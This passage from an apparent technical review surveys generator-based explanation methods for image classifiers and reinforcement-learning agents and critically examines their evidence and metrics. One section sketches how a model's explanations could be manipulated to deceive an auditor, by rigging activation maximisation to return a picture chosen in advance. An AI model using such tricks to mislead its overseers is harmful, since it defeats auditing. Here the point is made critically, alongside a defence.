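Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) cite Dombrowski and colleagues (2023) for a counterfactual search over a flow's codes. Their own method, *LeapFactual*, keeps an ordinary VAE, or a generator trained against a discriminator, and adds a flow between its codes and random noise. They train this flow by conditional flow matching. For a noise vector $u$ and the code $z$ of a real image, a network learns to predict the direction $z - u$ from a random point $(1-t)\,u + t\,z$ on the line between them. Following the predicted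 directions from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$ turns noise into a code, and following them backwards does the reverse.

The network also receives the class that the classifier assigned to the image, so the noise only needs to store the image's other features, such as the slant and thickness of a handwritten digit. To change a 9 into a 7, LeapFactual moves the code part of the way towards noise with the class set to 9, then back with the class set to 7. It repeats this until the classifier classifies the result as a 7.

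On handwritten digits, Cao et al. compared LeapFactual with a gradient search over the codes of the same VAE. The gradient search reached the requested class 82.8% of the time and LeapFactual 98.7%. LeapFactual also changed the digits less. Their area differed from that of the reconstructed original by 17% on average, compared with 25% for the gradient search. They attribute the gradient search's weaker result to gradients that become too small to move the code. LeapFactual needs only the classifier's answers, so it would also work with a person as the classifier. In a test on faces with CLIP standing in for a human judge, 20 leaps changed CLIP's answer in 99.3% of cases.

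The method does not close the reconstruction gap, because the VAE still encodes the image first. Using codes from a normalising flow or a diffusion model would help, but Cao and colleagues warn that flow matching takes much more computation with such long codes. Each new classifier also needs a new flow, though the flow for the digits was only a four-layer network.

A more serious problem for explanation is that the flow learns only from the classifier's labels. If two classifiers agreed on every training photograph of a lawn mower, one because of the mower and the other because of the grass, both would produce the same flow, which would add mowers and grass together. The classifiers could still stop the search at different points, but the direction of change would not show which feature each one uses.

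Cao and colleagues also offer a version that keeps editing the image after the classifier's prediction has changed, to make the image more typical of the new class. They tested it on a galaxy classifier trained on a fifth of the available data, with an accuracy of 81.1%. Adding ordinary counterfactuals to the training data lowered the accuracy to 79.7%, while adding the more typical ones raised it to 82.4%. However, the more typical images include changes beyond the one that altered the classifier's prediction.

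### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps. Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model, does this to the code of a VAE and decodes the result at the end. If $z_0$ is a clean code and $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise, the noisy code at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon,$$

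where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ is close to 0 for nearly pure noise and close to 1 for a nearly clean code. A network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $z_t$.

The target network's gradient can steer each denoising step, but it may be meaningless on half-denoised images because the target has usually not been trained on them. Training a copy of the target on noisy images would solve this, but the result would then be an explanation of the copy rather than of the target.

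Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, instead use the predicted noise $\hat{\epsilon}$ to estimate the clean code:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}.$$

They decode this estimate, pass the image through the target network and add the gradient of the target function to the predicted noise. Their target function measures how closely the image's features match a chosen set, but a neuron's activation could replace it.

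The estimate is worst at the start. When $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.01$, any error in the predicted noise becomes about ten times larger in the estimated code. The early steps also determine the layout of the picture, so Shirahama et al. repeat each of the first five steps 1,000 times and each later step eight times. With 1,000 denoising steps, a single picture requires 12,960 passes through the noise predictor, the decoder and the target.

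They also give the target a strong influence by scaling its gradient to the length of the predicted noise and then multiplying it by four. Some of the pictures are unrealistic. One wolf has impossible anatomy, and a picture meant to match a grey fox is unrecognisable. So even a powerful generator can produce implausible images if the target's influence is strong enough.

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) avoids the estimate by making the whole denoising run deterministic. The finished image then depends only on the starting noise and the text inputs, which can be adjusted by running the gradient back through every step. Storing all the steps would take too much memory, so the method recomputes them as needed.

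In one application, Augustin and colleagues searched for generated images on which two classifiers disagree as much as possible. One classifier was based on CLIP and compared each image with the class names. It labelled a spoon on a wooden table "wooden spoon" and a stone bridge "steel arch bridge". They then found real photographs with the same errors, which is good evidence that the errors were not artefacts of the generator.

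Shirahama et al. cite a training time for Stable Diffusion of more than 24 days on 256 A100 graphics cards. In total card time, that is about 37,000 times the four hours for the Atari VAE, ignoring differences in hardware. Using the finished model takes far less computation, and their search runs on a single card with more than 16 GB of memory. But a generator trained on ordinary pictures is unlikely to produce frames that follow the rules of Seaquest, so anyone explaining an Atari agent would probably have to train it further on game frames.

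### Searching over words

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the search further, to the words of a prompt for a fixed Stable Diffusion model. A language model fills gaps in a sentence, Stable Diffusion generates an image from the completed sentence, and the classifier's gradient adjusts a set of vectors that influence which words the language model picks. The search takes about ten minutes per class.

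They tested it on 30 ImageNet classes. For half of them, the classifier relied on core features of the object, and for the other half on spurious features such as the background. They generated 100 images per class and counted how many activated the right output.

| Prompt | Core classes | Spurious classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 86.4 | 43.1 | 64.7 |
| Description by ChatGPT | 78.5 | 41.2 | 59.9 |
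| Words found by DEXTER | 87.9 | 63.0 | 75.4 |

For the core classes, using the class name as the prompt worked almost as well as the search. Stable Diffusion already produces suitable pictures from the name, so a good picture of the class is weak evidence about the classifier. The 20-point gain for spurious classes is more informative, though the scores varied greatly from class to class. A search over words also cannot capture a faint texture that has no name.

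Carnemolla and colleagues call their method data-free because it needs none of the classifier's training data. It still depends on the large collection of captioned images used to train Stable Diffusion, and any biases in that collection can appear in the images it generates.

The target network has even less influence in *DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025). Its diffusion autoencoder stores an image's main content in one code and the remaining detail in another. The method groups the content codes of a class into clusters, and a linear classifier trained on the clusters supplies the directions in which to change an image. Its images were slightly more realistic than those of an earlier method, with a Fréchet inception distance of 9.26 compared with 11.0 (lower means closer to real images). But the search uses no gradient from a separate target network, so the images mainly show how members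 of a class differ from one another.

### Explaining the diffusion model itself

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) visualised features of a diffusion model. Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation, searches the codes of Stable Diffusion's own VAE for one that activates a chosen feature in the noise-predicting network. This network expects noisy codes, so before each pass the search adds the right amount of noise for the chosen denoising step. Adding noise improved some pictures and spoiled others. The method uses the decoder only to display the final code, because running the gradient through it would be about ten times slower.

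With Stable Diffusion's VAE as the prior, every search that started from random noise produced only fine-grained noise. This VAE mostly compresses images, and its code is a grid that preserves their layout. The search probably has the same difficulty as with convolutional codes, since it must adjust each patch separately. Most of Stable Diffusion's realism comes from its denoising process, which this search does not use.

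Szokalski and Modrzejewski solved this by starting from a picture that Stable Diffusion had generated with the chosen feature amplified. They also added jitter, filtering, a penalty on code entries with an absolute value above 3, and, for some targets, a penalty that keeps the entries' mean near 0 and their standard deviation near 1. The last penalty works much like the sphere in CF-OPT, because a code with that mean and standard deviation has the typical length.

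The choice of target also affected the pictures. Individual channels of the network gave mixtures such as eyes, paws and feathers. The pictures were clearer when the targets were features from a sparse autoencoder, which separates the layer's activations into features that are rarely active. One such feature produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The training images that activated it shared this diagonal composition but no common object. The amplified starting pictures did not show the diagonal, so it must have come from the search. For another feature, which usually produced human figures, the search at one denoising step returned little more than its starting picture.

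The diagonal strokes raised the feature's activation to 10.6, compared with a normal maximum of 3 to 4, so the picture exaggerates what the feature usually detects. Each search took about a minute on an A100 graphics card, and the whole study took about 12 hours on eight of them. The study used a sparse autoencoder that others had already trained. Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged the pictures by eye and studied a single layer, so it is uncertain how many of the model's features would give equally clear results.

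## What generated states have revealed about agents

Rupprecht and colleagues report three flaws they noticed by looking at generated states, one in an agent that plays Seaquest and two in agents that drive a simulated car. They confirmed two of the three by watching the agent act.

Most of the other images look much as a player would expect, and suggest that the agents respond to sensible things. In Name This Game, which also takes place under water, a search for critical states produced an image of the player close to the pipe that refills the air supply. In Kung Fu Master, it produced a fighter in poor health with enemies on both sides.

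### A submarine that runs out of air

Rupprecht and colleagues searched for Seaquest frames that maximise the Q-value of each action in turn. In many of these frames, oxygen was low. This makes sense for "up", which takes the submarine towards the surface, but low oxygen also appeared in the frames for every other action. They concluded that the agent had not learned how important surfacing is. When they then had it play several games, it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions with enemies.

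The games confirm that the agent handles oxygen badly, but the images are weaker evidence than they seem. A Q-value fixes only the agent's next action. A competent agent can go left once and surface afterwards, so "left" can have a high Q-value in a low-oxygen frame unless the oxygen is about to run out. The search also raises the value of one action without lowering the others. In a search for "left", a frame with Q-values of 5 for "left" and 9 for "up" scores higher than a frame with 4 and 1, even though the agent would go up in the first frame. Maximising the difference between the two Q-values would be a stricter test.

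The low oxygen could also come from the generator. It was trained on frames from an agent that often suffocates, so its training data probably contained many low-oxygen frames. If the agent ignores the oxygen meter, the search does not push the meter up or down, and it stays at whatever level the generator draws. That would support the conclusion about the agent, but low oxygen would then be just as common in frames decoded from random codes. Rupprecht et al. do not report that comparison.

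They interpreted low oxygen differently for another Seaquest agent, which was trained with the ACKTR algorithm and taken from a public repository. A search for critical states returned frames with low oxygen or nearby enemies, and they interpreted the low-oxygen frames as moments when the agent could either survive or suffocate. Both interpretations may be right, because the agents and target functions differed. But if low oxygen tends to appear whatever the target, its presence is weak evidence about either agent. A more direct test would repaint only the oxygen meter in real frames and check whether the Q-value of "up" changes.

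Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that they could have found the flaw in the 10,000 frames recorded for the generator, but say that reviewing a handful of generated images is much easier. However, watching a few games is also easy, and the evidence that established the flaw came from the games.

### Braking on empty roads

The first driving agent earned rewards for speed and for avoiding swerves and pedestrians. Its input combined greyscale images, depth and a segmentation map, which labels each pixel with a category such as road, car or person. When Rupprecht and colleagues searched for states that make it brake, cars and people were prominent in the results, but one of the three images they print shows an empty road.

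They describe this as unnecessary braking, a well-known problem in self-driving. The generated road may contain faint marks that a person would overlook but the agent responds to, so the flaw is still a hypothesis. A short drive along an empty road could show whether the agent brakes, but they do not report one.

### Pedestrians who never step out

For the other driving experiment, Rupprecht and colleagues built two environments. In one, pedestrians cross only at traffic lights or when no car is coming. This imitates data from real streets, where people rarely run in front of cars. In the other, pedestrians look at their phones and cross without paying attention.

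They trained an agent among the careful pedestrians and searched for states in which it predicted a low return. The 16 images in the paper show other cars, traffic lights and intersections, but none shows the car about to hit a person. They inferred that the agent had not learned how serious it is to hit a pedestrian. The agent ran people over when they moved it to the environment with distracted pedestrians.

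The absence of near-collisions from the images is evidence about the agent only if the generator could have produced one. Suppose it could, and that a fifth of the low-value images would show a near-collision if the agent had learned that they are dangerous. The chance of seeing none in 16 images would then be $0.8^{16}$, or about 3%, so their absence would be strong evidence that the agent had not learned this. But the generator is trained on frames recorded while the agent acts in its environment, and if the pedestrians there are careful, hardly any of those frames would show a near-collision. If the generator cannot produce one, the chance of seeing none is 100%, whatever the agent has learned.

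The drive among distracted pedestrians therefore provides nearly all the evidence, but it is hard to interpret precisely because Rupprecht et al. give no collision rate and no comparison with an agent trained among distracted pedestrians. Such an agent might also hit some of them.

The researchers had to think of this danger themselves, notice that the search's images did not show it, and build an environment to test it. The images would have been more informative if the generator had learned from frames with distracted pedestrians while the agent stayed the same. An even simpler test would be to check what return the agent predicts on real frames just before a collision.

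### How new the states are

A generator that only reproduced its training frames would be no better than searching through the recordings. To rule this out, Rupprecht and colleagues compared generated driving states with the most similar training frames, counting a pixel as different if any colour channel differed by more than 25%. Of the generated states, 99% differed from their nearest training frame in more than 10% of the pixels, 73% in more than 20%, and 16% in more than 30%.

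These figures show that the generator does not simply copy its training data, but defects in an image also raise the novelty score. A blurry building or a half-transparent car would increase it, and pure static would score higher than any of these states. The comparison also needs a baseline of new frames recorded in the simulator. If those frames typically differed from the training set by just as much, the generated states would be no more novel than ordinary frames.

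A visual comparison in Seaquest is somewhat more informative. The training frame whose target-function value was closest to that of the generated frame showed the submarine in a similar situation, but with the enemies in different places. The generator had apparently rearranged familiar objects, which is useful for testing an agent but does not amount to finding a new kind of danger.

All these interpretations come from the researchers, who knew the agents and environments well. They did not test whether other people would reach the same conclusions from the images.

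### Changing a frame to change the action

Olson and colleagues (2021) used counterfactual explanations to study agents. They trained an encoder to remove any information that reveals the agent's next action from its internal features. A generator then rebuilds the frame from the remaining information and a list of action probabilities. Changing the probabilities produces a similar frame in which the agent should act differently.

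In one study, counterfactual frames helped people who were not experts in machine learning tell a normal Space Invaders agent from one that could not see the laser cannon at the bottom of the screen. But Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL* that this task is easier than working out what an agent is trying to do, because it requires only a simple observation. If everything in the frames except the cannon keeps changing, the agent probably ignores the cannon.

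Their own method treats the problem like turning photographs of horses into zebras. It groups frames by the action the agent chooses and trains a generator $G$ to translate a frame $s$ from one group to another. A discriminator penalises unrealistic frames, and a classifier penalises frames that do not seem to belong to the requested action $a'$. A third loss keeps the changes small by requiring that translating the frame back to its original action $a$ restores it:

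$$\mathcal{L}_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert s - G(G(s, a'), a)\big\rVert_1.$$

The classifier learns to imitate the agent's choices on real frames. The agent never evaluates the generated frames during training, so the generator may learn what usually accompanies an action instead of what causes it. Huber and colleagues therefore ran the agents on the generated frames after training and counted how often they took the requested action.

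| Agent | Method of Olson and colleagues | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, normal reward | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for surviving | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see the cannon | 17% | 53% |

The new method works much better, but it still fails about half the time on the Pac-Man agents. Without steps to prepare the training data, such as removing duplicate frames and balancing the actions, the success rate for the normal Pac-Man agent fell from 59% to 45%.

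The test is also somewhat artificial. These agents take the last four frames as input so that they can detect movement, but the generator produces only one. Huber et al. gave the agent four copies of that frame, so every ghost appeared to stand still.

### What people learned about Pac-Man agents

Huber and colleagues then tested whether the frames helped people understand the three Pac-Man agents. For each agent, participants saw five important moments from its games and the action it took. One group saw nothing else. The other two groups could also move a slider that gradually changed each frame into a counterfactual one, made with either the older method or the new one. Participants chose up to two objects they thought mattered most to the agent's strategy and could score one point per agent.

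The average score out of 3 was 0.80 without counterfactuals, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The difference between the first and last groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). If the counterfactuals in the study failed as often as those in the earlier test, people learned something from them even though about half led the agent to choose the wrong action.

The groups were not entirely comparable, however. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded nobody from the group without counterfactuals, two from the group with the older method and seven from the GANterfactual-RL group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at the counterfactuals, which could not apply to the group without them. Removing inattentive participants mainly from one group may have raised its average. The 23 people left in the GANterfactual-RL group were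 also fewer than the 28 the researchers had calculated they would need.

Understanding an agent's strategy did not help people choose between agents. Participants picked which of two agents should play for them, once to score the most points and once to survive the longest. The groups performed about equally well. Huber et al. suggest that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent that eats blue ghosts can outscore one that survives longer, though people often assume that the agent that survives longest will score the most.

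The explanations that helped participants most in this study were not the ones they liked best. Participants who saw no counterfactuals rated their satisfaction at 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for those who saw counterfactuals from the older method. The researchers tested only whether GANterfactual-RL *increased* satisfaction, and the p-value of 0.996 suggests that it lowered it. Some participants complained about visual artefacts.

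### What the agent expected to find

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) generates a different kind of counterfactual, which starts from the action a user says the agent should have taken. A world model predicts the state that this action would have produced. A reverse world model, trained on the agent's own experience in reverse order, then uses that state and action to generate a plausible previous state. For example, if the agent walks past a place where it should have collected milk, the generated image might show the cow that was missing.

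The researchers tested the method with 70 people, using agents that made coffee in a simple two-dimensional world. The recipes included odd ingredients such as lava, so participants could not rely on common sense. Each agent had trained in a world that never changed, and the researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object. All participants watched a video of the agent and saw four snapshots from it, while 37 of them also saw a generated image of what the agent expected at each moment. Participants then had to identify the object and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing correctly.

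| Change to the world | Correct without generated images | Correct with generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 3% | 27% |
| Moved an essential object | 33% | 86% |
| Blocked an essential object | 27% | 62% |
| Removed an essential object | 42% | 84% |
| All four | 27% | 65% |

This effect is large, and the generated images did not make people slower. Participants who saw them also reported more satisfaction and less mental effort, unlike in the Pac-Man study.

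But the design strongly favours the generated images. Singh and colleagues deliberately overfitted the agents, so each had learned only the original world. The images generated from them therefore closely resembled that world before the change, and participants could find the answer by comparing pictures from before and after. Ordinary screenshots from training might have helped just as much, and a third group given them would have shown whether the generated images add anything.

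The reverse model is also not trained to make the agent prefer the requested action. It generates states that could have come before that action, on the assumption that the agent would have chosen the action there. Running the agent on each generated state, as Huber et al. did, would test this assumption.

The people who saw the generated images also trusted the agent more (p = 0.034), although they had just watched it fail four times. The study did not measure whether the agent deserved the additional trust, so the increase was not necessarily an improvement.

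### Agents with memory

Most of the methods above generate a single frame, which is not enough to explain an agent with memory. Many agents use recurrent networks, whose activations carry information from one moment to the next. Such an agent may jump because of a buzzsaw it saw several frames earlier. Searching for one frame that makes it jump leaves out the earlier frames that explain the jump.

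Chiswick, Braun and colleagues instead proposed generating whole sequences, in the talk *Understanding RL agents using generative visualization*, given by co-author Lee Sharkey. An unfinished written account, *Saliency as causality*, points out that an agent can also use its environment as memory. If the agent switches on a light, the light later affects its visual neurons, although no connection inside the network links the action to those neurons. Backpropagation can follow causes through the agent's network but not through an ordinary game program.

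The solution is to train a neural network to simulate the game and place the agent inside it. In simplified form, each step of a generated sequence is

$$(a_t, h_t) = A(x_t, h_{t-1}), \qquad (x_{t+1}, e_{t+1}) = G(e_t, a_t).$$

The agent $A$ receives the frame $x_t$ and its memory $h_{t-1}$, then produces an action and an updated memory. The simulator $G$ uses that action and its own internal state $e_t$ to produce the next frame. Together they form the decoder of a VAE, so a single latent code determines the sequence. Training updates only the simulator, leaving the agent's weights fixed. A gradient can then pass from an event late in the sequence back through every earlier action and frame to the code.

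This allows searches that make no sense for a single frame. Chiswick and colleagues searched an agent playing CoinRun for particular series of actions and for sequences in which its predicted return was much lower in the second half than in the first, a sign of an unexpected failure. They also tried to activate individual neurons in the agent's memory, but most results were hard to interpret, according to the draft. Combinations of neurons that tend to fire together gave more meaningful sequences, though the draft has only a placeholder for what they represent.

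To test their interpretations, the researchers altered the agent's memory. Whenever the memory moved in the direction they had associated with buzzsaws, they moved it in the direction for boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent then jumped onto buzzsaws much more often. This is a good kind of test because the agent's behaviour could have contradicted the interpretations. But the draft gives no numbers, only a note to add them, so the size of the effect is unknown.

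The simulator has to reproduce how the game behaves as well as how each frame looks. To check that it had learned the game and not just the agent's habits, the researchers replaced the agent with an untrained one and with a program that always jumps right. The simulated game still behaved roughly as it should, but some sequences continued after the character had reached the coin, when the level should have ended. The researchers had made the task easier by replacing CoinRun's background images with plain black. CaveFlyer, a game with more complicated movement, seemed out of reach for a simulator of that size, although they did not finish training one. The generated sequences also contain only the agent's most likely action at each step, so they would miss a dangerous action that it takes only occasionally.

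Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, address an agent's longer-term behaviour without generating a sequence of states. They train a VAE whose codes represent both what the agent observes and outcomes that describe its behaviour. They can then search for a similar situation with a different outcome, even if the agent's next action stays the same.

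### Beyond simple games

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and reports that few use counterfactual explanations. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) reports that researchers had so far applied such explanations to agents only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

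One example is a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, based on New York's. The agent decides how many bikes to move from one station to another. This task is more practical than playing Atari games, but it isn't a harder test of image generation, because the agent's input is a list of 38 numbers describing things such as the weather and how many bikes are at each station.

They adapted GANterfactual-RL to this kind of data and compared it with three methods that search for a counterfactual by trying out actions in the simulation. The generator's states were plausible in 82% of cases, compared with 100% for the other methods, which return only states that the simulation has reached. To count as plausible, a state had to satisfy three rules, including that no station may hold more bikes than its capacity. A state could satisfy all three and still have the wrong total number of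 bikes, so the true share of possible states may be lower than 82%.

The generator also changed about 69% of the numbers on average (26 of 38), while the best of the other methods changed 31%. With so many changes, it is hard to tell which one altered the agent's decision. The generator's main advantage is speed. After more than half a day of training, it produces a counterfactual in under a millisecond, while the other methods take between 35 seconds and about three minutes.

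Searching inside the simulation is therefore the better choice when the user can wait and has a simulator that can restart from any chosen state. A real city cannot be restarted this way. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether any of the four methods helps the people who run such a scheme.

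## Whether the image shows the network's preferences or the generator's

Low oxygen in a synthesised Seaquest frame could mean that the agent ignores the oxygen meter, or only that the generator often draws a nearly empty one. Every image found by searching through a generator is ambiguous in this way, because the target network and the generator both shape the image. Removing the generator would avoid this ambiguity, but an unconstrained search over pixels mostly produces static. The generator's value therefore depends on whether realistic images explain a network better than static does.

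### The argument for realistic images

The usual argument for keeping synthesised images realistic is that an explanation should describe how a network behaves on inputs that occur, and that its behaviour on other inputs can change without affecting this. If both premises are true, an off-manifold image may show something that never makes a difference in practice.

The earlier neuron, whose real inputs all have a zero in third place, illustrates the premise about changing behaviour. Training left it with the weights $(1.2, 0.4, 0.5)$. Replacing 0.5 with 50 would leave the score for every real input unchanged, but a saliency map would then give nearly all the importance to the third input, and a free search would move almost entirely in that direction.

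Someone could use this to deceive an auditor. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) showed, in theory and experiments, that widely used explanation methods are easy to manipulate, and warned against treating their output as proof that a system decides fairly.

A similar trick would work against activation maximisation. Let $d(x)$ be a small network that outputs 0 for game frames and 1 for anything else, such as static. Let $p$ be a picture that $d$ also rejects, perhaps a cartoon submarine. Then replace the neuron's activation $h$ with

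$$h'(x) = (1 - d(x))\,h(x) - d(x)\,\lVert x - p \rVert^2.$$

Nothing changes on game frames, but an unconstrained search from static now climbs to $p$ and stops there, so the auditor sees a picture that someone else chose in advance.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* proposes projecting an explanation onto the tangent space of the data manifold, the flat space that best matches the manifold near a given input. In the example, the projected explanation is $(1.2, 0.4, 0)$ whatever the third weight is. However, estimating the tangent space takes a lot of computation for large collections of photographs such as ImageNet.

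A search through a generator does something similar automatically. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the generator's output with respect to the code, a small step along the code's gradient changes the image by approximately

$$\epsilon\, J J^\top \frac{\partial h}{\partial x}.$$

This change always lies along the surface of images that the generator can produce. For example, if the generator turns the code $(z_1, z_2)$ into the input $(z_1, z_2, 0)$, the third weight has no effect on the search. But this protects against tampering only to the extent that the surface matches the real data. A generator may produce half-transparent enemies that never occur in the game, and someone could still tamper with the agent's response to them.

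For photographs, the premise about changing behaviour holds only approximately, because real images vary at least slightly in most directions. A large enough change to the leftover weights would therefore have some effect on the network's output for them. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also suggests that some patterns that look like noise help a network classify real photographs. The argument therefore shows only that static can mislead.

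### What a generator adds and hides

A generator can mislead too, because it adds details that the target network never asked for. Suppose that an image has just two features, an amount of lawn mower and an amount of grass, and that the generator learned from photographs in which the two have a correlation of 0.9. With a standard normal code $(z_1, z_2)$, it could work like this:

$$\text{mower} = z_1, \qquad \text{grass} = 0.9\,z_1 + 0.44\,z_2.$$

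Now take three neurons that respond to different things, and let each search move three units in the direction of its gradient.

| The neuron responds to | Free search: mower, grass | Through the generator: mower, grass |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mower | 3.0, 0.0 | 3.0, 2.7 |
| Both equally | 2.1, 2.1 | 2.9, 2.9 |
| Only the grass | 0.0, 3.0 | 2.7, 3.0 |

The free search separates the three neurons clearly, but the generator produces nearly the same image for all of them, a mower on plenty of grass, even for the neuron that does not respond to mowers. With a correlation of 0.3, the first neuron's image would contain only 0.9 units of grass, so the problem is worst for features that nearly always occur together, which are also the features people most want to tell apart.

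A generator can also hide a network's faults. Nguyen and colleagues synthesised 160-frame videos for a network that recognises human activities. Their generator produced single images, so nothing in it favoured smooth motion, and the resulting videos were not smooth from frame to frame. This suggested that the network did not use the order of the frames. They checked by shuffling the frames of a real video, which hardly changed the network's output. A generator trained to produce smooth videos would have hidden this flaw by making the result more plausible.

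The same generator also produces poor images of human and animal faces, so the image synthesised for a neuron may be unconvincing even if the neuron detects faces well.

### Networks trained on altered photographs

Nguyen and colleagues tested how much of the picture comes from the generator by keeping the generator fixed and changing the target network. They trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each to sort images into 2,000 classes, half containing ordinary ImageNet photographs and half containing altered ones. To make the altered photographs, they cut each one into quarters and rearranged them at random for one network, swapped the colour channels for another, and blurred the images for the third.

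For neurons trained on ordinary photographs, the search often produced coherent objects with natural colours and sharp detail. For neurons trained on altered photographs, the same generator produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. The generator alone therefore does not determine the pictures' layout, colour and sharpness.

This is good evidence, especially because both results came from the same network. It also shows that the generator can produce images very different from ordinary photographs, so the generator restricts the search less than one might think. But each network had to tell altered photographs from ordinary ones, which made the alteration practically part of the label. The alterations also affected the whole image, so the experiment doesn't show whether the search would be equally reliable for a smaller detail that usually accompanies an object, such as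 the grass under a mower. This was also the most favourable case, because the networks had the architecture that the generator was trained to invert.

Another control tested whether the method was at fault when pictures looked wrong. For some classes, the search had returned patches of fur instead of a whole dog, or a school bus half outside the frame. The researchers took five such classes, moved every photograph that showed the object in a standard view from each into a separate new class, and trained another network. For the new classes' neurons, the search returned a terrier standing on its feet and a complete bus with wheels and windows.

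In the original classes, only 2% of the school buses and 4% of the Irish terriers had been shown in standard views, compared with 31% of the table lamps and 49% of the bramblings (a kind of finch), which the search usually generated whole. The patches of fur probably showed accurately what the neuron had learned. Rejecting them as implausible and adjusting the search until a whole dog appeared would have made the explanation worse.

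Other results show the generator's influence. The images synthesised for ResNet were worse than those for GoogLeNet, whose architecture is closer to CaffeNet's, although ResNet is the better classifier (its top five predictions include the correct label 93.3% of the time, compared with 88.9% for GoogLeNet). A poor image therefore doesn't indicate a poor network. Recognisability also did not correlate with activation, so it is not a reliable measure of what a neuron prefers.

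The researchers also trained a network on only a tenth of ImageNet. It memorised those images and classified 20.2% of new ones correctly, yet the pictures synthesised for it were still recognisable. The generator may partly explain this, but the network had clearly learned a good deal, since 20.2% is about 200 times better than chance with 1,000 classes.

### Measuring faithfulness to the model

All of these comparisons were made by eye. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, tried to measure faithfulness and plausibility separately. They first used three methods to change an image of a 9 so that a simple handwritten-digit classifier would label it a 7. One result looked almost identical to the original, one looked like an adversarial example, and one looked like a real 7. The classifier was highly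 confident in all three, so its confidence could not show which explanation was best.

Their solution treats the classifier as if it were a generator. If $f_y(x)$ is its raw score for class $y$, one can define a distribution over inputs in which higher scores are more probable:

$$p_\theta(x \mid y) \propto e^{f_y(x)}.$$

They call a counterfactual faithful if it could be a draw from this distribution, and plausible if it could be a draw from the real inputs of class $y$. To sample from the classifier's distribution, they start from a random input and repeat

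$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial f_y(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \epsilon\, r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is fresh standard normal noise. This is activation maximisation with noise added at every step. Unfaithfulness is then the average distance from the counterfactual to these samples, and implausibility is its average distance to real training examples of the class.

Altmeyer and colleagues compared two ways of handling plausibility. REVISE, an earlier method, searches the codes of a VAE. Their own method, ECCCo, searches the inputs directly and penalises distance from the original input, a low raw score for the requested class, and uncertainty about which class is right. The table also includes a plain search, which only looks for a nearby input with the requested label. The housing data are tables of numbers. Lower values are better for every measure in the table.

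| Classifier | Unfaithfulness: ECCCo | REVISE | Plain search | Implausibility: ECCCo | REVISE | Plain search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, ordinary networks | 3.69 | 3.96 | 4.04 | 1.94 | 0.58 | 1.13 |
| Housing, networks also trained to generate data | 1.40 | 1.39 | 1.71 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Digits, simple network | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.247 | 0.420 | 0.301 | 0.344 |
| Digits, convolutional network | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.249 | 0.387 | 0.301 | 0.335 |

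With the ordinary housing networks, ECCCo's counterfactuals were 7% closer than REVISE's to the classifier's own samples, but more than three times as far from real data. With networks that had also learned to generate realistic data, the two methods were equally faithful and almost equally plausible. This supports Altmeyer et al.'s main claim that an explanation should look realistic only if the model has learned what realistic data look like.

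The table is weaker evidence that a VAE makes explanations unfaithful. REVISE was at least as faithful as the plain search in three of the four cases and nearly tied in the fourth. It trailed ECCCo by at most 7%, and by 2% or nothing on digits. ECCCo also has an advantage in this test because it directly raises the same raw score that determines where the samples lie.

Average distance is a questionable measure in any case, because samples in many dimensions, like the VAE codes discussed earlier, tend to lie further from one another than from their average. By this measure, a featureless average would count as more faithful than a genuine sample, and the average of many real inputs could count as more plausible than a real input. The measure may therefore favour blurry VAE outputs.

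A variant called ECCCo+ mildly restricts the search, to the main directions in which the data vary. For the simple digit network, this lowered implausibility from 0.420 to 0.306, close to REVISE's score, and raised unfaithfulness only from 0.243 to 0.246.

This definition of faithfulness is the most debatable part. For an ordinary classifier, noisy gradient ascent over pixels tends to produce static, so a counterfactual that is faithful by this definition should also look like static. The definition gives full weight to the classifier's behaviour on static, whether or not static ever occurs as an input, so anyone who accepts the argument for realistic images would reject the definition.

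### Adversarial examples from a generator

An image made with a generator can still contain adversarial noise. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) object that methods with a separate encoder neglect the classifier's features and decision boundaries. Their method uses the classifier as the only encoder. The boundary between two classes is flat in the space of the classifier's final features, so they move an image's features straight across it to their reflection on the other side. There, the classifier's confidence in the two classes is reversed. A generator trained for that classifier produces an image from the features at each point along the way.

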